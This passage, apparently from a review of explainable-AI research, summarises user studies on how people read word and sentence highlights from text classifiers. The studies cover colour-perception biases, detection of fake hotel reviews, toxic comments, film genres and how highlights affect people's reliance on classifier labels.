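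Schuff and colleagues chose the colours at random, rather than taking them from a classifier, and gave each worker a different set. A classifier might give long or emotional words higher scores, which would make it hard to tell whether readers were responding to the colour or to the word. With random colours, a tendency to rate long words higher has to come from the reader or the display.

No rating is the correct one for a given shade of red, so the researchers could not simply count mistakes. They instead fitted a statistical model, called a generalised additive mixed model, to predict the ratings from colour and other factors. In simplified form:

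perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + differences between participants and sentences

Each f is a curve whose shape the model learns from the ratings. The last terms allow for people who give high ratings in general or who respond unusually strongly to colour. Perceived importance is continuous, and the model divides it into the seven ratings. In the first experiment, values from 3.29 to 5.15 correspond to a rating of 4, and values from 5.15 to 7.1 to a rating of 5. If readers judged importance by colour alone, every curve except f₁ would be flat.

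### What affects the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect. In the curves plotted in Schuff's (2024) thesis, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, which includes these experiments, perceived importance rose by more than ten units between the lightest and the deepest colours. The other factors that mattered each changed it by about one unit or less, which is roughly half a step on the rating scale.

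Ratings increased with word length up to about eight characters and then decreased. The increase may occur because a longer word has a larger patch of red behind it. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers who see many shades are less sure which one is the maximum, so they are reluctant to give the highest ratings.

Workers also gave the same colour higher ratings as they saw more sentences, with no sign of levelling off by the 150th. They may have given lower ratings at first to leave room for stronger colours.

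Workers also rated a word lower when more of the words around it had deeper colours, even if its own colour was the same. One worker confused rank with rating, giving "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to have the third-darkest of four shades.

Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than neutral ones. People seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would use to judge the sentiment themselves. One worker noticed that a full stop was red but rated it only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. The ratings therefore combine how strong a highlight looks with how plausible it seems.

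In a second experiment, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that an AI system had supposedly checked for factual accuracy. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure again affected the ratings, but the colour ranking within the sentence did not. The effect of exposure levelled off about halfway through. Capital letters added 1.9 units for a word entirely in capitals and 0.4 for an initial capital.

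The third experiment used English reviews again, with 60 new participants and colours based on integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Word length, word frequency and colour ranking had significant effects, but sentence length and repeated exposure did not. Word length was the only factor besides colour that mattered in all three experiments.

### Bar charts and colour correction

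The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours.

In the bar chart, every word has a bar of the same width, separate from the text, so a long word gets no more colour than a short one. The top and bottom of the chart also mark the highest and lowest possible scores, so readers can judge a word without comparing it with the others.

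Colour correction keeps the coloured backgrounds but adjusts them to offset the expected misreading. It uses the statistical model from the first experiment in four steps:

1. Predict the perceived importance of a word from its colour, its length, its sentence and the other factors.
2. Predict the perceived importance of the same colour on a fixed reference word.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first. A positive difference means that readers will probably overrate the word, and a negative one that they will underrate it.
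4. Make an overrated word slightly paler or an underrated word slightly deeper, then move on to the next word.

The program goes through the sentence repeatedly because changing one word's colour changes the ranking of the others. For the review "Great people!", this removed 95% of the bias the model had predicted. The table shows which factors still significantly affected people's actual ratings.

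| Factor | Ordinary colours | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated exposure | No | Yes | No |
| Ranking within the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | No | Yes |

Bars made the curve for word length practically flat, as intended. They did not remove the effect of ranking, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to do so. Bars also appear to introduce an effect of repeated exposure, but the exposure curves for bars and ordinary colours did not differ significantly.

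The evidence for colour correction is weak. The researchers conclude that it counteracted the effect of repeated exposure because the exposure curve also became practically flat. However, exposure had no significant effect with ordinary colours in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to correct. Corrected colours also raised ratings overall by 1.1 units, while bars lowered them by 0.6.

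Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters affected the ratings only with corrected colours. This may be because the correction came from an experiment with random colours, in which sentence length did matter. If it matters less with integrated gradients, correcting for it creates a new distortion. Another weakness is that the reference word was 24.6 characters long, but the researchers had excluded words of 20 or more characters when fitting the model, so its predictions for that word were extrapolations.

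### The effect of neighbouring words

The ranking effect does not reflect where the other words are or how they relate to the rated word. The same five researchers later examined both factors in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023). They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that a model was deciding whether each one stated a fact. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP scores from a real neural network.

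The new statistical model kept the earlier factors and added the difference in colour between the rated word and each of its neighbours. It treated left and right neighbours separately and distinguished neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word from those that did not. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged to the same smallest grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey" or "New Zealand".

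Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO". Suppose that "York" has a medium red background. When colours were random, a deeper red on "New" made a word like "York" seem more important, and a paler red made it seem less important. The researchers call this assimilation. Adjacent words that do not form a phrase with "York", such as "since", had the opposite effect, called contrast. The deeper the red on "since", the less important "York" would seem.

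The table gives results for all four kinds of neighbour. Its ranges come from the plots in Schuff's thesis and use the same kind of scale as before.

| Neighbour | Effect with random colours | Range of perceived importance | Effect with SHAP colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation | 4.5 to 5.5 | Not significant |
| Left, no phrase | Contrast | 4.75 to 5.35 | Not significant |
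| Right, same phrase | Not significant | Practically flat | Assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium ones |
| Right, no phrase | Contrast | 4.9 to 5.2 | Not significant |

The largest range is one unit, for left neighbours in the same phrase. We can relate this to ratings by using the divisions from the first review experiment, in which a rating of 5 began at 5.15. In this kind of model, the probability of a rating of 5 or more is the sigmoid of (perceived importance − 5.15). If the perceived importance of "York" rose from 4.5 to 5.5, that probability would rise from about 34% to 59%. This is an upper estimate, because the range covers rated words of every shade, and the effect on a word of one shade may be smaller.

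The pattern changed with SHAP colours, where the colour of "New" would have had no detectable effect on the rating of "York", but the colour of "York" could have affected the rating of "New". Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another, whereas random colours do not. The SHAP group was also smaller. Both groups provide evidence that neighbours can matter, but the results differ on which ones. The researchers describe the study as a "proof of existence" for one plausible setting, with English text, crowdworkers and coloured words.

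The study also repeated some of the earlier tests. Word length and repeated exposure affected the ratings in both groups, but sentence length did not affect them in either. The paper reports that capital letters had an effect in both groups, but its table shows no significant effect with SHAP colours (p = 0.71). Word length therefore had the most consistent effect, which was significant in all five sets of ratings from coloured words. The same team collected all five sets, so an independent replication would strengthen this finding.

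### Consequences for highlight displays

These studies measured how people read a display, without asking them to predict a label or find a classifier's mistakes. Where the colours were random, there was no classifier to understand. The distortions also seem too small to explain why highlights improved people's predictions so little in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Arora and colleagues, because readers could easily tell strong highlights from weak ones. Readers could still invent a wrong reason for a highlight they had read correctly. The distortions matter more when someone needs to compare words with similar scores, such as deciding which of two medium-red words influenced the label more.

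If readers treat "New York" as a unit, an explanation could give the whole phrase one score. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group words before it calculates SHAP scores for the groups. Ten people used it to explain a language model's answers in tasks that included sentiment analysis and question answering. Four experts then compared these explanations with two automatic alternatives and judged the human-made groupings most helpful in 64% of comparisons. Because the experts judged helpfulness, the result does not show whether grouping helps readers perceive importance more accurately.

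Bars may be unpopular even if they remove the effect of word length. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a neural classifier. The highlights showed attention weights, which are numbers in the network that control how much it draws on each word. These weights appeared as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a horizontal bar under each word. The experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the type of article, average ratings ranged from 1.57 to 1.75 for bars and from 2.09 to 2.58 for background colour. Bars also caused the most frustration, at 49 out of 100, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text.

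All three displays showed the same kind of scores, so poor attention weights cannot easily explain why the experts liked bars least. But Carvallo and colleagues asked only five experts and did not test how accurately the experts read each display. The horizontal bars in this study also differed from the chart that Schuff and colleagues had tested. Bars may also slow reading, since *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) reports evidence that adding marks near text slows word recognition.

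## Spotting fake hotel reviews with highlights and with written guidelines

Most people can tell whether a film review is positive without help, but telling a fake hotel review from a genuine one is much harder. Classifiers trained on one well-known collection of reviews do this far better than people. Two studies used this collection to test whether people can learn from a classifier that is more accurate than they are.

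### A collection of commissioned fakes

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, built the first half of the collection. They paid 400 American crowdworkers a dollar each to write a fake review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker was given the hotel's name and website and told to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a customer. The researchers also took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor. They matched the lengths of the two sets and left out first-time reviewers, whose reviews were more likely to be fake. According to *Deception detection in text* (2021), the other half consists of 400 commissioned negative reviews and 400 genuine one- and two-star reviews from six websites, which brings the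 collection to 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews.

Three student volunteers judged 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake. Their accuracy was 62%, 57% and 53%, and only the most accurate volunteer did significantly better than chance. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% of them fake. A simple classifier that used only individual words was right 88% of the time, even on hotels it had not seen in training.

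In the researchers' best classifier, "chicago" counted more towards "deceptive" than any other feature. "My", "luxury" and "husband" also counted towards it, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" counted towards "truthful". Ott and colleagues suggest that people who have never been inside a hotel struggle to invent details of its layout, so they write about things outside it, such as their companions and the reason for the trip. These words are unintuitive, but they seem to reflect a real habit of writers.

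### Separating the effect of highlights from the effect of the label

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 80% of the collection. Like logistic regression, a linear SVM gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The trained model was right on 87% of the remaining 320 reviews. Crowdworkers practised on three training reviews, saw the answers, and then judged 20 of the 320 reviews each. Each condition had 80 workers.

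The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in a review, either all in the same blue or in darker blue for larger weights. The colour did not show which label a word counted towards, because Lai and Tan did not want to reveal the prediction. Another group saw the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. Some groups saw the predicted label, alone or with other information. One of these groups saw it with highlights on randomly chosen words.

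Lai and Tan define trust as the share of reviews on which people chose the classifier's label, so it measures reliance, not how people felt. The table uses the exact figures from Lai's 2022 thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, which includes both studies.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy | Trust | Trust when the label was right | Trust when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
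| Nothing | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| Similar reviews | 54.4% | – | – | – |
| Highlights, one shade | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Highlights, graded shades | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random highlights | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and graded highlights | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
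| Label and "87% accurate" | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Without the label, graded highlights raised accuracy by 6.5 points compared with no help. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the practice reviews. One worker noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a deceptive practice review and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

The label alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and adding graded highlights raised it by another 10.6. Random highlights in their place raised it by 7.4, so only about 3 points of that gain depended on marking the right words. Real highlights did increase trust significantly more than random ones (p < 0.001), so people were responding to more than the colour.

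Compared with the label alone, graded highlights increased trust by 14.3 percentage points when the classifier was right and by 14.1 points when it was wrong. People became more willing to follow the classifier without getting better at noticing its mistakes. Their accuracy rose because the classifier was right on 87% of the reviews. Following more of its correct labels added about 12.4 points to their accuracy (0.87 × 14.3), and following more of its wrong ones subtracted about 1.8 (0.13 × 14.1). If half the labels had been wrong and people had followed them at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 53% with or without the highlights. The figures for wrong labels are less certain because they come from only about 42 reviews, each judged by five people per condition.

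In every condition with a label, people followed correct labels somewhat more often than wrong ones. The difference was significant only with the accuracy statement and with random highlights. A person who accepted every label would have scored 87%, well above any group's average.

Lai and Tan also gave some groups false statements about the classifier's accuracy. Telling people it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, still raised trust from 64.4% to 74.5%. When the statement added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10, trust was only 66.8%. Neither the bare 50% figure nor the random highlights were a reason to rely on the label, yet each raised trust by about ten points. Extra detail can evidently make a prediction more persuasive even when the detail is irrelevant.

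### Why "Chicago" needed explaining

Lai and Tan concluded that people need to learn what highlighted words mean before they can use them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested this idea with short tutorials. The title refers to a fake review that thanks a hotel for making Chicago "a wonderful stay". The highlights mark "chicago" as a sign of deception, which is puzzling because any guest might name the city. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a visit are more likely to name the city, whereas real guests mention specific places.

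They argue that this kind of puzzle is common when a classifier discovers patterns instead of imitating people. An object recognition classifier learns to copy human judgement because people supply its labels. But whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel does not depend on anyone's judgement of the text, and the words that predict it may surprise everyone.

One type of tutorial consisted of six written guidelines, which Lai and colleagues paraphrased from three research papers:

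- Deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband, business or a vacation.
- They use more emotional language, so fake praise is more positive than real praise and fake complaints are more negative than real ones.
- Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location".
- Deceptive reviews contain more verbs, such as "eat" and "sleep".
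- They contain more superlatives, such as "cleanest" and "worst".
- They contain more pre-determiners, such as "what" in "what a lovely day".

Each guideline describes a language phenomenon, but none mentions city names. To understand why "Chicago" was highlighted, readers had to connect it to the guideline about concrete language themselves. Later researchers had language models explain the word directly.

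The guidelines also describe fake reviews in general more than they describe the SVM in the experiment. The research behind them used several classifiers, which did not support every rule. For example, when Ott and colleagues trained a classifier on parts of speech, it gave pre-determiners a slight weight towards "truthful". The guidelines' rule about pre-determiners may come from one of the other two papers.

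The other type of tutorial used ten training reviews. Participants guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the true label, the SVM's label and the ten most important words. Green words counted towards "genuine" and red words towards "deceptive", and deeper colours marked larger weights. A sentence below listed the red and green words but did not explain why they went with either label.

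Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews in three ways. The first was random selection. The second, SP-LIME, looks for a set of reviews that covers as many of the important words as possible. The third, spaced repetition, counts a word as covered only if it appears in two reviews at least three places apart, so that people see it again after a gap. Another group read the guidelines both before and after the spaced examples. The SVM happened to be right on all ten reviews, so the examples gave people no practice at spotting its mistakes.

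Before the main experiments, the researchers asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while doing the task. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and applied some of them. Of the 12 who had seen ten selected examples, seven relied on memorised words or patterns. One of them recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words indicated one label or the other, and they invented reasons to help themselves remember.

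### Tutorials with and without live help

In the first large experiment, 480 crowdworkers each judged 20 reviews with no help from the classifier. Five groups had completed a tutorial, while the control group had not.

| Tutorial | Accuracy afterwards | People who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
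| Spaced examples | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced examples | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random examples produced a significant improvement, of about six points each. The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that people learned more from written guidelines than from ten randomly chosen reviews with coloured words. People's opinions of the tutorials differed much more than their scores. Ninety per cent found the combined tutorial useful, compared with 61% for the random examples, even though the latter led to slightly higher accuracy.

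Lai and colleagues suspected that people could not remember everything they had learned. In a second experiment, another 480 crowdworkers all completed the combined tutorial, then received different kinds of live help while they judged the reviews.

| Live help after the tutorial | Accuracy | Trust when the label was right | Trust when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
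| Blue highlights | 57.8% | – | – |
| Red and green highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Red and green highlights, label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines available | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and "86% accurate" | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

Red and green highlights raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while blue ones did not help. Adding the classifier's predicted label, the guidelines and the accuracy statement brought no further significant gain. Lai and colleagues see this as an advantage of coloured highlights, because people did about as well without seeing the predicted label and so kept more control over their own decisions.

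However, red and green highlights almost reveal that decision. The SVM adds up its word weights, and the highlights show the ten largest weights in the review and which label each one supports. Someone who sees mostly dark red can guess that the SVM predicted "deceptive" without thinking about the review. This label leakage could explain much of the gain. The blue highlights marked the same words without showing which label each one supported, and people who had just completed a tutorial on those words still could not use them.

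One hopeful result is that people who saw the label with red and green highlights followed correct labels 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the gap was only 5 points for people who saw the label with graded blue highlights. The tutorial or the new colours may have helped people notice mistakes, but the two experiments also used different participants. Making the guidelines available did not widen the gap, which was about 11 points in that group.

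### Why the simpler classifier was easier to learn from

A third experiment compared the SVM, which classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, with BERT, which classified 90.9% correctly. Another 480 crowdworkers saw highlights but no labels while they judged reviews, and half of them first completed a tutorial of spaced examples. Some of the BERT groups saw red and green highlights from LIME. Others saw blue highlights based on attention weights, which don't show which class a word supports.

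| Source of the highlights | Accuracy without a tutorial | Accuracy with a tutorial | People who found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| BERT, attention | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |

LIME's highlights for BERT are the fairer comparison with the SVM's highlights because both used red and green. After a tutorial, people were about eight percentage points more accurate with the SVM's highlights than with LIME's, although BERT was the better classifier.

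One likely reason is that the SVM's important words are more consistent. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the important words of several classifiers on three tasks, including fake hotel reviews. They measured the entropy of those words, which is low when the same few words keep appearing and high when importance is spread over many. The important words of deep classifiers had higher entropy than those of simple ones. Ten reviews explained with BERT may therefore highlight many words that never come up again. Consistency is also a likely reason fixed word weights taught people more than local scores did in Arora and colleagues' editing experiment.

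The SVM's highlights already had a five-point advantage over LIME's among people who had seen no tutorial, so consistency across the tutorial examples cannot fully explain the difference. Another possible reason is that LIME only approximates BERT, so its ten words may be a less reliable guide to the label. The tutorial added 8.7 points for the SVM and 5.7 for LIME, but the researchers do not report a test of that difference. The experiment shows that the SVM's highlights were more useful overall, but it provides weaker evidence that people learned more from its tutorials.

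### Learning the task or understanding the classifier

All these experiments measured how well people spotted fake reviews. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish this ability from understanding the classifier. They class both hotel-review studies as tests of how well people could judge whether a review was fake and, where people saw the predicted label, whether that label was wrong. Neither study asked participants to predict the classifier's labels. Arora and colleagues did, also with hotel reviews, and found that no explanation significantly improved participants' guesses.

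Accuracy on the task cannot replace that test, because a good classifier's labels mostly match the true ones. Someone who could reproduce the SVM's every output would spot fake reviews with 87% accuracy, and someone who could recognise every fake but knew nothing about the SVM would predict its outputs with the same accuracy. Their answers would differ only on the reviews that the SVM gets wrong. For example, if a real guest writes, "My husband and I loved Chicago", and the SVM labels the review "deceptive", someone who understands the SVM would expect that label, while someone who is good at recognising fakes would call the review genuine. Researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge by asking participants for both the SVM's label and the true label on such reviews.

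Chen and colleagues also argue that explanations derived from a model can improve people's understanding of how the model decides, but cannot by themselves improve their understanding of which labels are correct or when the model is wrong. To notice an error, people must compare the explanation with something they already know about the task. Most readers can see that it is a mistake to mark "terrible" as praise, but few know enough about fake reviews to judge whether "Chicago" is a sign of one. This fits Lai and Tan's finding that highlights increased trust in the model's right and wrong labels by the same amount.

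The guidelines were meant to supply the missing knowledge, and the six-point gain without live help shows that people learned something useful. The gain could have come from memorising that "my" and "Chicago" are signs of a fake, or from understanding that invented stays lack concrete detail, and the result does not show which. People had also learned about one particular kind of fake, written for a dollar by people following instructions, which may differ from reviews written to defraud customers.

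Lai, Liu and Tan mention a case that would help distinguish memorising from understanding. A guest reviewing a New York hotel might mention Chicago only to compare the two cities. Someone who had memorised "Chicago" as a sign of deception would still count it as one, while someone who knew why it predicts fakes in this collection would see that the reason no longer applied. The paper's experiments could not test this because every review was about one of 20 Chicago hotels.

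## Catching a classifier's mistakes with highlighted text

In the hotel-review experiments, the classifiers made few mistakes, and most people knew too little about fake reviews to recognise them. Other researchers chose texts that people can judge better and included many that the classifier had mislabelled. The results conflict, even though highlights should help readers reject a label when they show that it depends on an irrelevant word. Highlights made no difference to accuracy on toxic comments, helped people reject wrong film genres, and sometimes seemed to make people miss more mistakes.

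### Toxic comments

Toxicity is a matter of opinion, so Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used crowdworkers' ratings to define the right answers. Fifty-four crowdworkers rated each of 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the researchers sorted the comments into four bands by the share of raters who found them toxic (up to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Another 480 crowdworkers each guessed the bands of 48 comments and earned five cents for every correct guess.

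The classifier consisted of two neural networks. The first selected words and phrases from the comment, and the second used only that selection to predict how toxic the comment was. The highlights showed exactly the text that the second network used. They marked only evidence of toxicity, and comments that the classifier rated as harmless had few highlights or none.

On ordinary comments, the classifier chose the right band 86% of the time. Carton and colleagues deliberately included so many of its mistakes in the experiment that it was right on only 37.5% of the comments, so people could not become more accurate just by following the classifier more often, as they could in Lai and Tan's study.

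The table shows the results for each group of 80 people. The paper's "false negatives", "false positives" and correct answers add up to 100%, so the false negatives appear to be guesses in too low a band and the false positives guesses in too high a band.

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% |
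| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| Label | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% |
| Label and the most toxic passage only | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% |
| Label and toxic keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% |

Seeing the classifier's label increased people's agreement with it by about ten points, and they followed the label whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights to the label changed their accuracy by only 0.1 points. Carton and colleagues recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Highlighting keywords from a separate logistic regression classifier, which marked the same words as toxic whatever the context, worked about as well as the neural network's own highlights.

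Highlights did affect which mistakes people made. Among those who saw no label, highlights significantly increased the share of guesses that were too low and reduced the share that were too high. People seem to have focused on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic passages the classifier had missed. Carton and colleagues also found that people were more willing to question highlighted evidence of toxicity than a lack of highlights.

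They also suggest that accuracy did not improve because readers can already see which words might offend. The hard part is judging how many other people would object, and highlights do not help with that. Written explanations may help more, since Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, found that explaining the prejudice implied by a comment helped people recognise subtle toxicity.

The one clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing the label added 1.7 seconds per comment, and highlights removed that delay.

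### Film genres

In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) obtained a better result with whole sentences. They trained 16 logistic regression classifiers, one for each film genre, on plot summaries. Two hundred crowdworkers then judged whether the two or three genres that the classifiers had assigned to a film were all correct. Half of the films had at least one wrong genre. Each person judged 40 films, ten in each of four conditions, and the order of the conditions varied.

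The researchers chose the highlights by running each genre's classifier on every sentence separately. They highlighted a sentence if the classifier gave it a probability above 50% for the genre, using a deeper colour for higher probabilities. Participants clicked on a genre to see its highlighted sentences.

| Shown with the plot and the genres | Accuracy | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
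|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| Confidence scores | 57.7% | 82.0% | 66.6% |
| Highlights | 60.4% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| Confidence scores and highlights | 62.2% | 83.1% | 58.9% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Half of the predictions were wrong, so it equals twice the overall acceptance rate minus the acceptance rate for correct predictions. The paper's closing remark that people still accepted "about 40% false positives" seems to refer instead to the share of accepted predictions that were wrong.

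Highlights alone made people agree with the classifiers significantly less often, but the 2.7-point gain in accuracy was not significant. Highlights and confidence scores together produced a significant gain of 4.5 points. Since confidence scores alone did not help, Qu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the highlights. The scores may have helped people decide where to look, because participants who had them spent their highlighting time less evenly across the genres.

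Highlights can expose a classifier's mistakes. In one example, a classifier wrongly labelled a film "Crime", and the most strongly highlighted sentence introduced a Los Angeles insurance agent "with a problem on his hands". The classifier had probably associated "agent" with detectives and spies. A reader can see both the likely cause of the error and that the sentence doesn't support the label.

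The benefit appeared larger for some difficult genres. For films labelled "Period Piece", accuracy rose from 38% with no help to 51% with highlights. This was the only one of the 16 genres where the effect of the condition differed significantly, so it may be a chance result. Even with both kinds of help, people accepted well over half of the wrong predictions.

### When a highlighted sentence makes no sense

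The same three researchers, Qu, Arguello and Wang, later interviewed people about how they used these features (*Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, 2023). The 30 participants, who all had or were studying for a graduate degree, checked the topics that classifiers had assigned to medical abstracts. Each person judged 12 abstracts with no help and 12 with confidence scores and highlighted sentences. Half of the topics were wrong.

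Accuracy was 60.0% without help and 63.1% with it. The difference was not significant, but the film study had found a similar gain with many more participants. People's ratings of how well they understood the predictions rose much more, from 3.3 to 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants reacted in different ways when they could not see why a sentence mattered:

- Some took it as proof of an error. One person would "confirm the system is wrong" when the most influential sentences made no sense.
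- Some stopped using the help altogether. Ten people described losing trust after finding mistakes in it.
- Others blamed their own lack of knowledge and looked up the medical terms in the highlighted sentence.

People who reject a label because its highlights seem odd will be wrong if the label is correct but depends on an unintuitive feature. Twelve people also thought a deeper colour meant more keywords about the topic, although a single strong word could produce the same colour.

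Highlighted sentences that seemed to make sense also caused mistakes. Some people accepted a wrong topic because a highlighted sentence contained a relevant keyword, without checking whether the sentence described the article's main subject. For example, the keyword might appear only in a remark about future research. Others read only the highlighted sentences and missed important information elsewhere, much as Carton and colleagues had suspected of their own participants.

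*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Springer and Whittaker that found a similar loss of trust. Participants wrote about their experiences, and a program judged the emotion in the text and highlighted words. Participants thought well of the program at first, but were disappointed to discover that it scored individual words and ignored the context.

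### Highlights added to confidence scores

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether highlights help people who are about as accurate as the classifier. Such people and the classifier may each correct some of the other's mistakes. Crowdworkers labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with about 100 people in each condition. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier, a relative of BERT, was right 84% of the time.

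The control group saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Other groups also saw words that LIME selected, either for the predicted label alone or for both labels. All participants learned after each review whether their answer was correct. A bonus for scoring above 90% gave them a reason not to follow the classifier blindly.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the classifier's predicted label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that label. The last two figures did not differ significantly. On the book reviews, highlights again brought no significant gain over confidence scores.

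The beer result combined two opposite effects. People who saw highlights for the predicted label did better than those who saw only the label and confidence when the classifier was right, and worse when it was wrong. The same happened in a third task, in which people read written explanations of answers to law-school admission questions. But on the book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. These comparisons depend on few texts, since the classifier mislabelled only eight reviews in each set.

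Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily recognise most of the classifier's mistakes on the book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the classifier, compared with 23% of those who judged beer reviews.

The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting evidence for both labels when the classifier's confidence was below about 89%. People then followed its uncertain predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Having a person choose the highlights did not significantly raise accuracy either, although more participants called the explanations useful.

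### How average accuracy can hide missed mistakes

Highlights can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose a classifier sorts 200 customer messages into "urgent" and "routine" and gets 180 right. Staff check the labels, first without highlights and then with them.

| | Correct labels accepted, of 180 | Wrong labels rejected, of 20 | Right decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
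| Label only | 144 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 156 (78%) |
| Label and highlights | 162 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 168 (84%) |

Accuracy rises by six points, while the number of mistakes that staff catch falls by half. The benefit depends on how often the classifier is right. If that share is r, the change in accuracy in percentage points is

10r − 30(1 − r),

which is positive only when r is above 0.75. With the same behaviour and a classifier that was right half the time, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%.

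Chen, Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). In one of their two tasks, 13 people guessed from online biographies whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The other task, predicting income, used a table of personal details rather than text.

Each participant first judged 16 biographies alone, then judged them again with the classifier's label while thinking aloud. For eight biographies, participants also saw LIME highlights. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar biographies from the training data, with their true and predicted professions. The classifier was right on ten of the 16. The last two columns of the table combine counts that the paper reports separately.

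| Shown with the biography | Accuracy on all | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| Label and highlights | 64% | 89% | 23% |
| Label and similar biographies | 71% | 85% | 49% |

When people saw the label and highlights, their average accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly, while their accuracy on the biographies the classifier had mislabelled fell by half, which was statistically significant. When they saw similar biographies, their accuracy improved where the classifier was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

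The participants' comments suggest that highlights interfered with their own judgement. One described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. In ten cases, people who had answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong label with highlights. In four of these cases, they disagreed with the highlights, for example because the marked words seemed meaningless, but still accepted the label.

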